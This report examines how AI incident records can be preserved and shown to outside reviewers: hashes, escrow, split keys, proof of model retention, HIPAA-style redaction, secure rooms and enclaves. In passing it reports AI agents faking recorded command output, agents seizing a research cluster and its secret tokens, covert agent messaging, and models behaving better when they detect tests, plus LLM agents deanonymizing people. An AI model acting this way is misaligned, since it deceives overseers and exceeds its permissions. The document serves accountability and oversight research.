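A matching hash is evidence that a record hasn't changed since someone computed the hash, but the record may already have been false by then. In about 7% of the transcripts METR read, agents had faked some of the recorded actions. In one of them, the agent appears to run a command that prints the word REAL, but the recorded output is SPOOFTEST because a hidden process had replaced the command. Even if OpenAI had hashed that transcript the moment the agent finished, the hash would match the false version. The fakes METR found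 were small tests and easy to spot, but METR could not exclude subtler ones. The best protection against those is a second log, for example of network traffic, kept where the agents cannot reach it.

The record may also be incomplete. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026), which combines hash trees with a public anchor for the root, lists completeness as a "non-goal". The system protects the events it records but cannot ensure that every event gets recorded. Similarly, a developer could hash 285 transcripts and leave out a thousand others. Numbering the runs in advance would expose some gaps, but not a run that nobody logged.

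### Depositing a copy

Escrow protects against the developer losing the record or refusing to produce it, which hashes cannot do. Software companies have used escrow for decades. A business that depends on a supplier's program usually receives only a version it can run, without the source code needed to repair it. So the supplier deposits the source code with an escrow agent, who gives it to the business if the supplier goes bankrupt.

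A software escrow contract has three parties: the supplier, the customer (the beneficiary) and the agent. It lists what the supplier must deposit, how often the supplier must update it, and how thoroughly the agent will check it. Updates matter because a deposit several versions out of date is of little use. A cheap check confirms that the files open and match the list, while a more expensive one involves building the program from the deposit to see whether it works. The release conditions typically include the supplier's bankruptcy and its failure to maintain the software. To request release, the customer notifies the agent, the supplier has a fixed time to object, and an arbitrator settles any dispute. The contract also covers the agent's annual fee, any charges for extra checks, and the return or destruction of the deposit at the end.

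Some firms now offer escrow for AI systems. Codekeeper's *What is AI escrow?* describes deposits of model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), prompts, training data and deployment settings, which the escrow agent releases if the vendor fails, stops supporting the system or changes its terms disruptively. These contracts are meant to keep the customer's business running, so nearly every part would need rethinking for incident evidence.

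An incident has no obvious beneficiary, so the escrow contract would have to name one, perhaps the reviewer, the company that suffered the harm or a regulator. Release conditions are harder to set. Bankruptcy is a matter of public record, but the parties would argue about whether the developer had withheld something important. It would be better to choose events that an outsider could verify, such as a court order, a regulator's written request, or the developer's failure to give the agreed reviewer access by a set date.

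An escrow agent can't tell whether an encrypted archive contains transcripts or random noise, so the reviewer could open a random sample before the developer seals the archive and check it against the published root. The developer should pay for the full term at the start, because an agent that depends on the developer for next year's payment has a reason to keep it happy. The contract should require notice to the beneficiary before anyone destroys the deposit, and should require the agent to keep the deposit at least as long as any law requires the developer to retain its own unredacted copy.

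### Splitting the key

Encryption protects a deposited archive from the escrow agent and from thieves, but someone has to hold the key. If the developer holds it, the deposit is useless in a dispute, and if the agent does, the developer has to trust the agent completely. In 1979 the cryptographer Adi Shamir published a way to split a key so that any two of three holders can recover it together but none can do so alone.

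If the key is 42, the developer picks another number at random, say 7, and draws the line 42 + 7x. At x = 1, 2 and 3 the line has the values 49, 56 and 63, and each holder gets one of these along with its position. Any two holders can then work out the key. The first and third, for example, see that the line rises by 14 over two steps, or 7 a step, so its value one step before 49 is 42. A holder with only the 49 learns nothing useful, because a line through that one point could have any value at x = 0, where the key is. Real systems use very large numbers and arithmetic that wraps around, like a clock. With ordinary numbers, a holder who knew that the line was rising would know that the key was below 49. To require three holders out of five, the developer would use a curve that takes three points to determine.

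If every key holder must take part in decryption, one lost key makes the record unrecoverable. The International Association for Cryptologic Research ran its 2025 election with three trustees, all of whom had to help decrypt the result, so that no two could collude. One trustee lost his key, and nobody could recover the result (Schneier, 2025, *IACR Nullifies Election Because of Lost Decryption Key*). The association ran the election again, this time requiring only two of the three trustees to decrypt the result. heise online's *WTF* calls this a slight weakening of security, which is fair because two trustees can now collude. But a lawyer holding a key at an AI company could lose it too, so the weakening may be worth accepting.

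For an incident record, the key might be split among the developer, the reviewer and an arbitrator. The reviewer and arbitrator could then open the archive over the developer's objection, which is the main reason to have such an archive. The developer and arbitrator could open it if the reviewer closed down. Splitting the key does not stop someone from deleting the archive, so there should be copies in more than one place.

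### Escrow of the model itself

On July 28, OpenAI (2026) announced that it had "deactivated, encrypted, and restricted" the research model behind most of the attack. According to its later technical report, OpenAI had shut down all work with that family of models and locked the weights by July 23, although another checkpoint from the family turned up on July 29. On July 25 it stopped training and using the model and models derived from it. It moved the checkpoints to restricted storage, removed the available copies from their original locations and began changing the encryption keys.

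These are sensible ways to contain a dangerous model, and much better for a future investigation than deleting it. But the July 28 statement includes neither a hash nor a commitment to keep the model until a certain date, so outsiders have to trust that the sealed file still exists and that it is the model that ran in July.

An escrow firm could hold a copy of the weights, but that would give thieves a second target. *Proof of retention*, a post on the forum LessWrong about preserving retired models, proposes that the developer keep the file itself, register a hash when it archives the model, and periodically publish a short mathematical proof that it still has the file. Publishing the hash again would not be enough, because the developer could keep the hash and delete the model. In one method, a checker picks random blocks of the file and asks for an answer that the developer can compute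 only if it still has those blocks. If 1% of the blocks were missing, checking 300 would reveal the loss about 95% of the time.

The post estimates that storage costs a few hundred dollars a year, or about $10,000 over thirty years with backups, which is well under 0.1% of the cost of training. It calls this method strictly safer than escrow because it creates no new copies. That is right about theft, but proving that the developer has the model doesn't oblige the developer to let anyone use it, and METR's problem in July was that it could not query the model.

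The post also concedes that a developer could register a file of zeros and keep it unchanged. An outside auditor would have to confirm that the file is the real model, perhaps by running it on prompts from the incident and comparing its replies with the recorded ones. That comparison works only if the developer has also kept the settings, tools and surrounding software from the original run.

### Choosing a custodian

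| Custodian | Security | Cost | Trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | No new copy to steal, but the incident may have compromised its systems | Mostly storage | Low, since it may have most to lose from the contents |
| Neutral firm | One more copy, though encryption and a split key limit the damage from theft | Annual fee, plus checks and release | Higher, if the developer does not choose and pay the firm alone |
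| Public body | Varies, and a store of many companies' secrets would attract spies | Public money or a levy on developers | High for the public, low for a developer that the same body may sue |

Developers tend to argue that the record is safest with them, which is probably true of model weights but less convincing for logs. When OpenAI's agents took over its research cluster, they also obtained authentication tokens for the service that stores the company's cloud secrets. An archive within reach of those systems would have been less safe than an encrypted copy at an ordinary storage company.

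A public body has authority that a private firm lacks, but it may also be the developer's opponent. The attorneys general who wrote to OpenAI said in that letter that they intended to take "decisive action" against it. A company in that position will not volunteer its unredacted staff messages. Developers would more easily accept an agency that investigates accidents but cannot prosecute, though it would need the staff and equipment to protect the evidence it held.

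The best arrangement probably differs by type of record. The developer can publish the root of a hash tree immediately, since this reveals nothing. It can give a neutral firm an encrypted copy of the transcripts, logs and messages, with the key split three ways. It can keep the weights itself, provided it regularly proves that it still has them.

A web search for AI incident records held by a neutral custodian finds proposals and sales pages, but no actual deposit. One may exist, since escrow contracts are often confidential, but it would be unsurprising if none did. Software suppliers deposit their source code because customers insist on it before they buy, and no one has had that kind of leverage over an AI developer after an incident. Even the attorneys general, who could threaten sanctions, asked only that OpenAI keep the records itself.

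## Removing personal and dangerous details: what medical records teach

Once the original is safe, somebody has to decide what to remove from the copy that a reviewer reads. The developer has to remove enough to keep outsiders from reading about the health or finances of people who had nothing to do with the incident, but leave enough for the reviewer to explain what happened. Hospitals have faced this choice for decades because medical researchers need patients' records, and US law has exact rules for it. Those rules are a good guide for incident review, especially the contract for researchers, which is more useful here than the better-known list of details to delete.

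### One transcript, six treatments

Imagine an AI agent that handles email for a dental clinic and sends a patient's report to the wrong person. The invented transcript reads:

| Time | Entry |
|---|---|
| March 14, 16:52:10 | Dana Whitlock, manager of a clinic in Truro, asks the agent to send Tom Reyes his X-ray report |
| 16:52:31 | The agent searches the address book and finds Tom Reyes, 41, and Tomas Reyes, 67 |
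| 16:52:40 | The agent reasons: "Tomas is probably Tom's full name, so either address should do" |
| 16:52:42 | The mail program warns that the recipient's date of birth does not match the report |
| 16:52:43 | The agent sends the report to Tomas Reyes |

The agent took two patients for one because their names were alike. The warning came only a second before the email went out, so the agent may not have read it in time. Here is the second entry after each of the usual treatments:

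| Treatment | Second entry |
|---|---|
| Deletion | No entry |
| Masking | The agent searches the address book and finds XXXX, XX, and XXXX, XX |
| Consistent pseudonyms | The agent searches the address book and finds Patient A, 41, and Patient B, 67 |
| Generalising | One day in March, the agent searches the address book and finds Patient A, in his 40s, and Patient B, in his 60s |
| Paraphrase | The agent looks up the patient and finds two possible matches |
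| Summary statistics | The agent chose the wrong recipient for 3 of 2,140 emails |

Deleting the search entry leaves a request about one patient followed by an email to another, and an investigator might reasonably suspect a corrupted address book. Hashing each entry separately would at least show that one was missing. Masking preserves the fact that the search found two people, but the last entry then shows only that the agent sent the report to XXXX, so nobody can tell which of the two received it.

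Consistent pseudonyms solve that problem by giving each person the same label throughout, so the investigator can see that A's report went to B. But they also hide the resemblance between the names, which caused the mistake. They would hide the same kind of resemblance in the transcript of Anthropic's capture-the-flag incident, in which the model attacked a real company whose name nearly matched a fictional one. The developer can add a note that two names are similar, but only if whoever does the redacting already knows that the similarity matters.

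Generalising the time to "one day in March" hides the one-second gap and prevents the investigator from matching the transcript to the mail server's log. Shifting every timestamp by the same secret amount would keep the gaps, but the investigator still couldn't match the two records. A paraphrase loses the agent's "probably" and "should do", which suggest that it was guessing. Summary statistics don't explain this email, but they help the investigator estimate how often the agent makes this mistake, which the transcript doesn't show.

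Consistent pseudonyms are usually the best starting point. A developer who removes more detail than that should have a specific reason and tell the reviewer what it is.

### The medical rules

The main US rules on medical privacy are based on the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act of 1996 (HIPAA). They bind hospitals, insurers and their contractors, so they would not normally cover an AI developer's records. The regulation, in eCFR's *Other requirements relating to uses and disclosures of protected health information*, gives a hospital two ways to de-identify health information.

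The safe harbor method is a checklist of 18 kinds of identifier that the hospital removes, whether they belong to the patient or to the patient's relatives, employers or household: names; places smaller than a state; dates more exact than the year; phone numbers; fax numbers; email addresses; Social Security numbers; medical record numbers; health plan numbers; account numbers; certificate and license numbers; vehicle identifiers; device identifiers; web addresses; IP addresses; fingerprints, voice prints and other biometrics; full-face photographs; and any other unique number, characteristic or code. The first three digits of a ZIP code may stay if more than 20,000 people live in the area they cover. Ages may stay too, but any age over 89 becomes "90 or older". The hospital must also have no actual knowledge that the remaining information could identify someone. As an example of information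 that could, the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) describes a record that lists the patient's occupation as "former president of the State University".

Under this method, the clinic's transcript would lose the patients' names, the town and all the times, but could keep the ages. It could also keep Dana Whitlock's name, because the rule does not require a hospital to remove its own staff's names. Incident records contain many staff names, so a developer that borrowed the checklist would have to decide separately whether to remove them.

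Expert determination is more flexible. Someone with suitable statistical knowledge must find that there is only a "very small" risk that an anticipated recipient could identify a patient from the data, alone or combined with other reasonably available information. The expert must also document the analysis. HHS sets no number for "very small". Some experts put an expiry date on their findings, because technology and the amount of public information change. Because the risk depends on who is expected to receive the data, an incident record that would be unsafe to publish may be safe enough to show to three researchers who have signed an agreement.

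One measure available to the expert is k-anonymity. A table is k-anonymous if each person in it shares their identifying details with at least k − 1 other people in the table. The identifying details are the ones an outsider could look up elsewhere, such as age, sex and ZIP code. In HHS's example, four patients become 2-anonymous when the hospital removes their sex and makes the other details vaguer:

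| Original age, sex and ZIP code | Released age and ZIP code | Diagnosis |
|---|---|---|
| 15, male, 00000 | Under 30, 0000* | Diabetes |
| 21, female, 00001 | Under 30, 0000* | Influenza |
| 36, male, 10000 | Over 30, 1000* | Broken arm |
| 91, female, 10001 | Over 30, 1000* | Acid reflux |

Someone who knows that a 15-year-old boy from ZIP code 00000 is in the table can narrow him down to two rows, but can't tell whether he has diabetes or influenza. If both rows listed diabetes, they would reveal his diagnosis, so k-anonymity does not fully protect people even in a table.

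HIPAA also allows a hospital to release a limited data set, which is still legally protected health information. The hospital removes 16 direct identifiers but can leave in full dates, towns and ZIP codes. It may release the data only for research, public health or health care operations, and only under a data use agreement that names the permitted uses and who may see the data. Recipients promise to use appropriate safeguards, report any misuse, hold anyone working for them to the same terms, and not identify or contact the patients. If the hospital learns of a pattern of serious violations and can't end them, it must stop sharing data with the recipient and report the recipient to the government.

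This is the best of the medical models for incident review. Someone investigating the dental clinic's email would still have the exact times and the town, but a contract would forbid anyone to look up the patients. A developer could adopt nearly all of these terms without waiting for a law.

### Tracing people from what is left

Removing names is not enough to make records anonymous. In the best-known evidence for this, the computer scientist Latanya Sweeney estimated in 2000 that ZIP code, birth date and sex together single out 87% of the US population. HHS uses a more cautious figure of over 50%, and says the share falls to about 0.04% if the table gives only the year of birth and the first three digits of the ZIP code. Making details less specific can therefore work very well on tables.

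Even when a record is unique, an outsider needs a second source that lists the same details alongside names, such as a voter roll, to identify the person. HHS notes that voter rolls were free in North Carolina but cost over $15,000 in Wisconsin. For free text, the equivalent obstacle was the hours of skilled work needed to recognise someone from what they had written, and language models have removed much of that work.

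In December 2025 Anthropic published 1,250 partly redacted interviews about how people use AI at work. In *Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers* (2026), Tianshi Li examined 24 interviews in which scientists had mentioned specific projects. Li used AI agents with web search to match the projects to published papers, and identified six of the scientists. Lermen, Paleka and colleagues then identified nine out of 33 in *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (2026), though they had to judge the matches by hand and could not be certain of them.

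The same team ran a cleaner test on 338 users of the forum Hacker News who had linked their own LinkedIn profiles. The researchers removed the links and other direct identifiers, then asked an agent to identify each person. It got 226 right, or 67%, and about nine in ten of the names it offered were correct. Each attempt cost between $1 and $4. The researchers point out that people who link their real names are easier to find than most anonymous users. The interview results also call for caution, because Wen and Li searched all 1,250 interviews and could verify matches for only 43, or 3.4%.

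To measure which defences work, Wen and Li (2026), in *AgentDoxx*, wrote 822 artificial interviews based on real people who had introduced themselves on Reddit. The five strongest of 15 model configurations each identified 47 to 48% of them. The researchers then took 143 interviews that at least one model had cracked, treated them in different ways, and ran 12 configurations on each version:

| Treatment | Characters changed | Identified, average | Identified, best model |
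|---|---|---|---|
| No further treatment | 0% | 75% | 97% |
| Masking names with standard software | 0.42% | 62% | 85% |
| Masking, then paraphrasing | 1.50% | 46% | 66% |
| Removing the most revealing passages | 2.64% | 35% | 56% |
| Swapping details for false ones | 0.85% | 34% | 57% |

Masking names helped little. The software looks for names and similar items, but ordinary phrases still identified people, such as a job description next to a project and a span of years. Inserting false details worked as well as removing whole passages and required fewer changes, but it is a poor choice for an investigation because a reviewer might base a conclusion on one of them. Several models also discounted the false details, treating the contradictions as transcription errors.

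Reviewers increasingly use AI agents to read transcripts, and those agents could identify people without anyone intending it. When Wen and Li instructed the models to respect privacy, the average identification rate fell to 22%, but in 37% of the cases where a model withheld a name, it had already found the name by searching. Switching off web search is a better precaution, and it also stops the agent from sending details of the record to a search company. Even without it, three of the models could still name 15 to 28% of the interviewees from memory.

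### Why chat transcripts are harder than hospital tables

An expert can check the fixed columns of a hospital table one by one for details an outsider could look up, but a transcript has no columns. Every long conversation is unique, so k-anonymity would require the developer to cut each one until it matched several others, which would leave little to investigate. HHS says that hospitals must remove recognisable identifiers from free text as well as from tables, but nobody can list in advance every phrase that might point to a person.

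Transcripts also contain information about people other than the user. Someone asking for help with a difficult email to a sister describes the sister, who has not consented to this. An AI agent's transcript may include entire inboxes, customer files and source code that the agent opened while working.

Some of this information is private even if nobody can be identified from it. A company's unreleased product plan is just as valuable to a rival after the author's name is removed. The medical rules address this problem only indirectly, because they are mainly meant to prevent a diagnosis from being linked to a person. That text can remain private without names became one of OpenAI's main arguments in the largest dispute so far over handing AI transcripts to outsiders.

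### The 20 million ChatGPT logs

The New York Times and other publishers and authors are suing OpenAI in New York for training its models on their work. They wanted ChatGPT conversations as evidence. The news organisations sought 120 million, and in 2025 the two sides agreed on a sample of 20 million. The news organisations expected to receive the whole sample, but OpenAI said it had agreed only to search the sample and hand over the relevant conversations.

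On November 7, 2025, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang, who handles disputes over evidence in the case, ordered OpenAI to de-identify and produce all 20 million conversations. In its objection, OpenAI (2025) called this one of the largest transfers of private information that a US federal court had ever ordered. OpenAI's de-identification process removed names, contact details and identifying numbers, but it was not designed to remove private details about a user's finances, immigration status or trading strategy. OpenAI also said that the Times had resisted handing over its staff's chat logs. OpenAI proposed using search terms to find conversations related to the publishers' work. The news organisations themselves estimated that these made up at most 0.006% of the total. Automated classifiers could describe the rest without anyone reading them.

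*OpenAI Loses Privacy Gambit* (Lee, 2026) reports that Judge Wang disagreed with OpenAI and found that the unrelated conversations mattered too, because OpenAI's fair use defence depends partly on whether ChatGPT competes with the publishers, and ordinary conversations are evidence of that. District Judge Sidney Stein upheld the order on January 5, 2026. He accepted that users' privacy interests were sincere but thought they were adequately protected by the reduction from tens of billions of logs to 20 million, the de-identification, and an existing protective order that restricts what the parties may do with evidence. He added that users had given their words to OpenAI voluntarily, unlike people whose phones have been tapped.

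Critics who took the users' side were not convinced that de-identification would protect them. *Judge Orders OpenAI To Give Lawyers 20 Million Private Chats*, a commentary on the November order, argued that anonymised chats can still reveal who wrote them, and the studies of redacted interviews support that. But the judges also relied on a protective order, which is a reasonable safeguard against the lawyers' experts trying to identify people. It offers less protection against a leak, and the users had no say in the disclosure.

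*Volume of redactions in ChatGPT discovery logs 'mindboggling,' US judge says* (Whitford and Rubenfeld, 2026) reports that on January 15 Judge Wang said OpenAI had redacted the conversations far too heavily, calling the redactions "frankly mindboggling", and told the company to redo the work quickly and redact less. *OpenAI Faces Sanctions Fight Over ChatGPT Logs*, from the news digest Particle.news, summarises the publishers' filings, which alleged that billions of redactions had hidden the names of news outlets and reporters, and that OpenAI had hashed the conversations' identifiers. If so, the process had removed much of what the publishers were looking for. That could easily happen by accident, since software that masks names will mask bylines. An incident reviewer would have the same problem if the harm involved a named company.

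In March Judge Wang ordered OpenAI to hand over another 88 million conversations. Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President's Diary in IP Suit* (2026) reports that these dated from before OpenAI installed a filter to stop ChatGPT from reproducing protected text. In July the news organisations asked the court to punish OpenAI for deleting logs and for concealing, over two years, that it had tools to search for the organisations' content. An OpenAI spokesperson told the Associated Press, in *News outlets urge a judge to sanction OpenAI* (2026), that the allegations were "blatantly false" and part of an effort to invade users' privacy. Moreno's *OpenAI Fights Sanctions Bid In News Copyright MDL* (2026) reports that the penalties could include barring OpenAI from relying on the 20 million conversations itself. OpenAI filed its opposition on August 14. At the start of November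 the publishers were still waiting for a ruling on summary judgment, which could settle the main copyright questions without a trial, according to Rijo's *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times* (2026).

OpenAI's proposal to search first and produce only what was relevant would have protected far more people. In an incident review, however, that approach would let the developer decide what counts as relevant, as OpenAI could during METR's first two visits. A reviewer could accept a search if the reviewer chose the search terms and also read a random sample of what the search left out.

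### When the content is the danger

Pseudonyms protect people, but they don't make a working exploit or instructions for making a nerve agent any less dangerous. The developer has to treat this material separately, and the right treatment depends on how long it stays dangerous.

Passwords and access keys are the easiest details to handle because their owner can cancel them. The developer can then replace each one in the reviewer's copy with a label such as "credential 3", so the reviewer can still follow where the agent found it and where it used it. The owner should cancel them before redaction, because a redactor going through millions of transcripts will miss some.

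An exploit stays dangerous until the owners of the affected software have installed a fix, which can take months. In the meantime, the developer might describe the flaw and withhold the code. Without the code, a reviewer would struggle to judge how skilled the agent was or whether the fix works. Withholding it may also give little protection, because a description of an unfixed flaw may be most of what an attacker with a good model needs. OpenAI's models solved most of the tasks in ExploitGym, which also specify the weakness in advance. It would be safer to show the full code to a few security specialists and publish nothing about the flaw until the fix is out.

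Weapons instructions stay dangerous because, unlike software flaws, they can't be patched. The steps that a cautious developer would remove are also the evidence. If a chatbot helped someone who was trying to make a toxin, the reviewer needs to know whether its answer was correct, and can't find out from a copy with the quantities blacked out. One or two people with the right expertise, and a security clearance where the law requires it, should therefore read the original. They can tell the other reviewers whether the instructions would have worked and whether they went beyond what is in textbooks. As with HIPAA's expert determination, the others rely on a qualified person's documented judgment.

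HHS also warns experts who prepare several versions of the same data to make sure that nobody can combine them to identify a patient. The warning applies at least as much to information about weapons. One incident report might leave out the ingredients and another the temperatures, and each might look safe to whoever approved it, but together they would reveal both. Somebody has to keep track of what earlier reports have disclosed, including reports from other companies, and no single developer can do that.

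## Where and how reviewers see the record

How much a developer has to remove from a record depends partly on where the reviewer will read it. A transcript that would be unsafe on a reviewer's laptop may be safe enough on a computer that never leaves the developer's building. But the arrangements that prevent leaks also hinder the reviewer, who needs to search widely, run programs over the material and go back later to check details.

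### Locked rooms

US courts have managed this trade-off for years, because a company suing over a patent or a trade secret often needs to see its opponent's source code. The federal court for Northern California, which covers Silicon Valley, publishes a model order for these cases. The owner loads the code onto a secured computer with no network connection, in a secured room, often at its lawyers' office. The other side's experts can read and search the code there but can't copy it electronically. They can ask for printouts of limited portions for use in court papers, but not just to read the code on paper. The owner may watch the experts, but only to check that nobody copies or transmits the code.

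The limit on what escorts may watch for would be useful in incident reviews too. An escort who sees which files a reviewer opens learns where the investigation is heading and could warn colleagues before the reviewer interviews them. A developer could promise, without giving anything up, that escorts will look only for copying and won't report what the reviewers read.

In the copyright suit that book authors brought against OpenAI in San Francisco, the two sides agreed in 2024 on a similar room for inspecting training data. Visitors to OpenAI's offices had to show identification, sign a log and leave recording devices outside. Unlike METR in the Hugging Face investigation, the plaintiffs' experts could ask a judge to order something better if the computer was too slow or the files were unreadable.

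### The developer's own devices

A locked room works for a reviewer who only needs to read the record. A reviewer testing a working system also has to run code on it, so the developer may prefer to lend them a laptop that its security team controls.

OpenAI hosted one researcher each from METR and Redwood Research for the pilot review of its system for monitoring AI agents. The review ran from July 21 to August 11, 2026, overlapping with the Hugging Face investigation. The researchers could use internal code and documentation and talk to some technical staff. The Straits Times reports that both had an escort on site and worked on OpenAI-issued devices that "never left the premises". In March, METR had published the results of a similar exercise at Anthropic, in which one staff member spent three weeks testing part of that company's monitoring.

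The reviewers could not independently tell readers about OpenAI's redactions to the short public summary of their 61-page report, unlike in the Hugging Face review, which OpenAI hosted during the same weeks. According to UA.News' *Evaluators find vulnerabilities in OpenAI monitoring system*, which relays a CNBC report, the evaluators said they had not intended the pilot to give the public full transparency about the monitoring system. That is a good reason to leave details out of a summary but a weaker reason not to mention the redactions, because a note that OpenAI had removed two paragraphs would not help anyone evade the monitor. METR and Redwood said they expected more transparency in future evaluations.

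Borrowed devices protect the developer well, since it can record everything that happens on them and wipe them afterwards. Reviewers are more exposed, because the developer administers the devices and could in principle read their notes and half-formed suspicions. A reviewer could ask for an encrypted folder that the developer can't open, though the developer would then want to inspect anything the reviewer took out of the building.

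The assessments that OpenAI announced in November take the same general approach over a longer period. Depending on the evaluation, assessors may receive saved model checkpoints, source code, training and evaluation data, monitoring systems and documentation, and may talk with staff, according to the company's list quoted in ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) says six Apollo staff will work inside OpenAI under "scoped rules of access".

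The main thing missing from the record is staff conversations. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, told NPR (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026) that none of the assessors has access to OpenAI's internal Slack. If an employee OpenAI has not pre-approved approaches Apollo's team, the team must bring in OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI told NPR that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that there is a process for getting statements about what they learn informally.

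These limits may be tolerable in a study of how a model behaves, but they would be serious in an incident review. In a review, messages are often the only evidence of who knew about a problem, and employees would probably be reluctant to say anything awkward in front of the company. In October METR proposed that outside researchers should ideally have access to code and infrastructure "comparable to what an employee studying similar questions would typically have", as Mother Jones reported.

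### Reading from a distance

In a secure data environment, the reviewer logs in remotely to a computer that somebody else runs. The reviewer can read the data there and run programs on it, but can take out only results that the operator has approved.

The European Union has put this arrangement into law for online platforms. Under Article 40 of the Digital Services Act, researchers can apply for unpublished data from platforms and search engines with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU to study risks to society, such as the spread of illegal content. A national regulator vets the applicants, who must belong to a research organisation, be independent of commercial interests, disclose their funding, show that they can protect the data and publish their results free of charge. Detailed rules that took effect on October 29, 2025 let the regulator require researchers to use a secure environment,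 whose operator must log access, confine each researcher to the approved data and supply enough computing power for the project. A platform can object that access would expose trade secrets or weaken its security, but the regulator decides.

Article 40 is a useful model because a public body, rather than the company, decides who gets access and on what terms. However, it was not written for AI incidents, and it would cover a developer's records only if the developer also ran one of these very large services and the research concerned that service.

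Whoever runs the environment can also damage the reviewer's work. In the New York copyright case, OpenAI gave the news publishers two virtual machines for searching its training data. In November 2024 the publishers told the court that OpenAI's engineers had erased their programs and search results from one of the machines. OpenAI recovered much of the material, but without the original folder structure and file names, and the publishers said their experts had to redo a week's work. They did not allege that the erasure was deliberate. OpenAI blamed a configuration change that the publishers had requested, and denied that any files were lost. Daily backups would have preserved the work, and a neutral operator would have prevented suspicion that OpenAI erased it on purpose.

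Some developers let reviewers keep sensitive material on the reviewers' own systems, which is more convenient but increases the risk of leaks. In an update on its security, METR (2026) disclosed two attacks from the spring. In March, a researcher with no access to sensitive material set up a web application whose login check failed without warning. An attacker got in, told an AI agent to reveal its access key, and over three weeks used about $600,000 worth of a developer's publicly available models. METR did not notice at first, partly because its evaluations routinely use huge volumes of text and the developer had provided the credits for free.

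The May attack came closer to a serious leak. A flaw in METR's public transcript viewer made it possible to query unpublished evaluation data, and someone had accidentally put some sensitive output from developers' models into the same database. An independent security researcher found the flaw and reported it. Attackers had also probed that part of the site, but METR saw no sign that they had discovered the flaw. METR has since separated its public site from its internal systems and hired a security lead. METR deserves credit for publishing all this, but a developer could reasonably cite the May attack as a reason not to let transcripts off its premises.

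### Asking without reading

A query-only interface lets the reviewer ask questions of the data and get answers, usually totals, without seeing any individual record. OpenSAFELY, a system for research on English patients' medical records, works this way. Researchers write their programs using made-up patient records. The system runs the programs on the real records where they are stored, publishes the code, and has trained checkers review the resulting tables before release.

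Totals can still reveal information about individuals. Suppose a reviewer can query a log showing which of 212 employees opened a security alert, but the interface won't report any number below ten. The reviewer asks how many did not open it, and the answer is 203. The reviewer then asks the same question but excludes the head of security, and the answer is still 203. The head of security must have opened the alert, because otherwise the second number would have been 202. Rounding every answer to the nearest ten would have hidden this by giving 200 both times. The operator also needs to look at a reviewer's questions together, since each of these was harmless alone.

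The larger problem with queries is that an investigator has to know what to ask. METR's reviewers could have counted every appearance of PHASEONE on the agents' message board without learning that it was the name of an agent. Queries work better for checking that a reviewer hasn't missed something. OpenAI had copied roughly 20 million entries from the board's storage, and METR worked directly with the 1.2 million that began with the prefix the agents used for messages. An OpenAI researcher helped the team examine a random sample of the remaining 18.8 million, which did not look like deliberate communication.

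Outside testers of AI models usually work through an interface where they send prompts and read replies. How much of a model's output they can see varies by developer. For *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, which tested whether models would sabotage safety research, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) could read the full chain of thought of Anthropic's models but not of OpenAI's GPT-5. Replies alone may also mislead, because a model that recognizes a test may behave better than it otherwise would. For this reason, Apollo Research argues that outsiders need deeper access, including to a model's internal workings.

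### Processors that hide the data

Some processors can set aside a protected area, called a secure enclave, whose memory even the machine's owner is not supposed to be able to read. This could let a reviewer run a program on a developer's records without seeing the records or revealing the program's secret contents to the developer, such as the warning signs it looks for.

The two sides agree on the program that will handle the data. The processor loads it into the enclave, computes its hash and signs the hash with a key that the manufacturer built into the chip. Each side checks the signature and confirms that the hash belongs to the agreed program. The developer then sends its encrypted records, the reviewer sends its encrypted list, and both release their keys to that enclave alone. The program decrypts the records and the list inside the enclave, compares them and outputs only what the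 two sides agreed to, perhaps the number of matching transcripts.

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, tried this approach with Anthropic and OpenMined, a nonprofit that develops privacy software. They wanted to show that an evaluator could test a model without obtaining it and without revealing the test questions to the developer. The trial was a proof of concept using low-stakes stand-ins, so it is evidence that the mechanism works but not that a developer would trust it with its most valuable model. Anthropic's *Confidential Inference via Trusted Virtual Machines* (2025) describes research on related technology to protect what Anthropic's customers type.

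An enclave does not prevent a badly written program from revealing too much, so someone on each side has to check the code. The hardware is also vulnerable. In 2025, academic researchers extracted secrets from protected Intel and AMD processors by attaching equipment costing under $1,000 to a computer's memory. An attacker needs physical access to the machine, which its host has, so for an incident review it would be better to put the machine in a data center that neither side controls.

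Even a perfect enclave would help with only part of an investigation. A reviewer could use it to count the transcripts that mention a particular company, and several developers could use it to search for the same attack without showing each other their logs. But to learn why an agent did something, a reviewer has to read what it wrote.

### Who gets in

Developers worry about leaks through people as much as through computers, because a reviewer can remember a training method without copying a file. In *How We Protect Confidential Information*, METR (2026) says it checks recruits' backgrounds and references, then trains them one to one, with mock questioning by someone trying to get secrets out of them. It sorts information into six levels of confidentiality. Staff refer to each unreleased model by an animal codename such as "playful-panda", and only those evaluating a model can see its output.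 METR also warns staff against confirming that they lack access to something, since a listener could work out from enough denials what the staff can access.

An outside auditor examined the security controls on METR's evaluation platform for METR's *2025 SOC 2 Type 1 Report*. A Type 1 report covers whether the controls were suitably designed on a given date. For a Type 2 report, the auditor also tests whether they worked over a period of months, which would give developers more reassurance.

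In US litigation, each side proposes its own experts. Under the Northern California order, it must disclose an expert's résumé, current employer and sources of professional income over the previous five years. The other side has a week to object, and if the dispute reaches the judge, the objector must show that the risk of harm outweighs the need for that expert. A developer in a voluntary review doesn't have to justify an objection. Mother Jones reports that in many cases OpenAI can approve each member of the November teams. OpenAI needs some say because it may know of a conflict of interest that the reviewer doesn't, but an unexplained veto could keep out a critic. Requiring written reasons for a veto, with a neutral person to settle disputes, would solve most of this problem.

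The hardest question is whether reviewers may also work at rival companies. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* found that developers and evaluators were discussing two safeguards against leaks: having the developer's employees observe the outside teams, and barring an evaluator based at one company from working at another at the same time. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* includes conflict disclosures and cool-off periods among its protocols. OpenAI's *Professional Services Security Measures* already forbids subcontractors' assigned staff to provide similar services to another AI lab at the same time without written approval.

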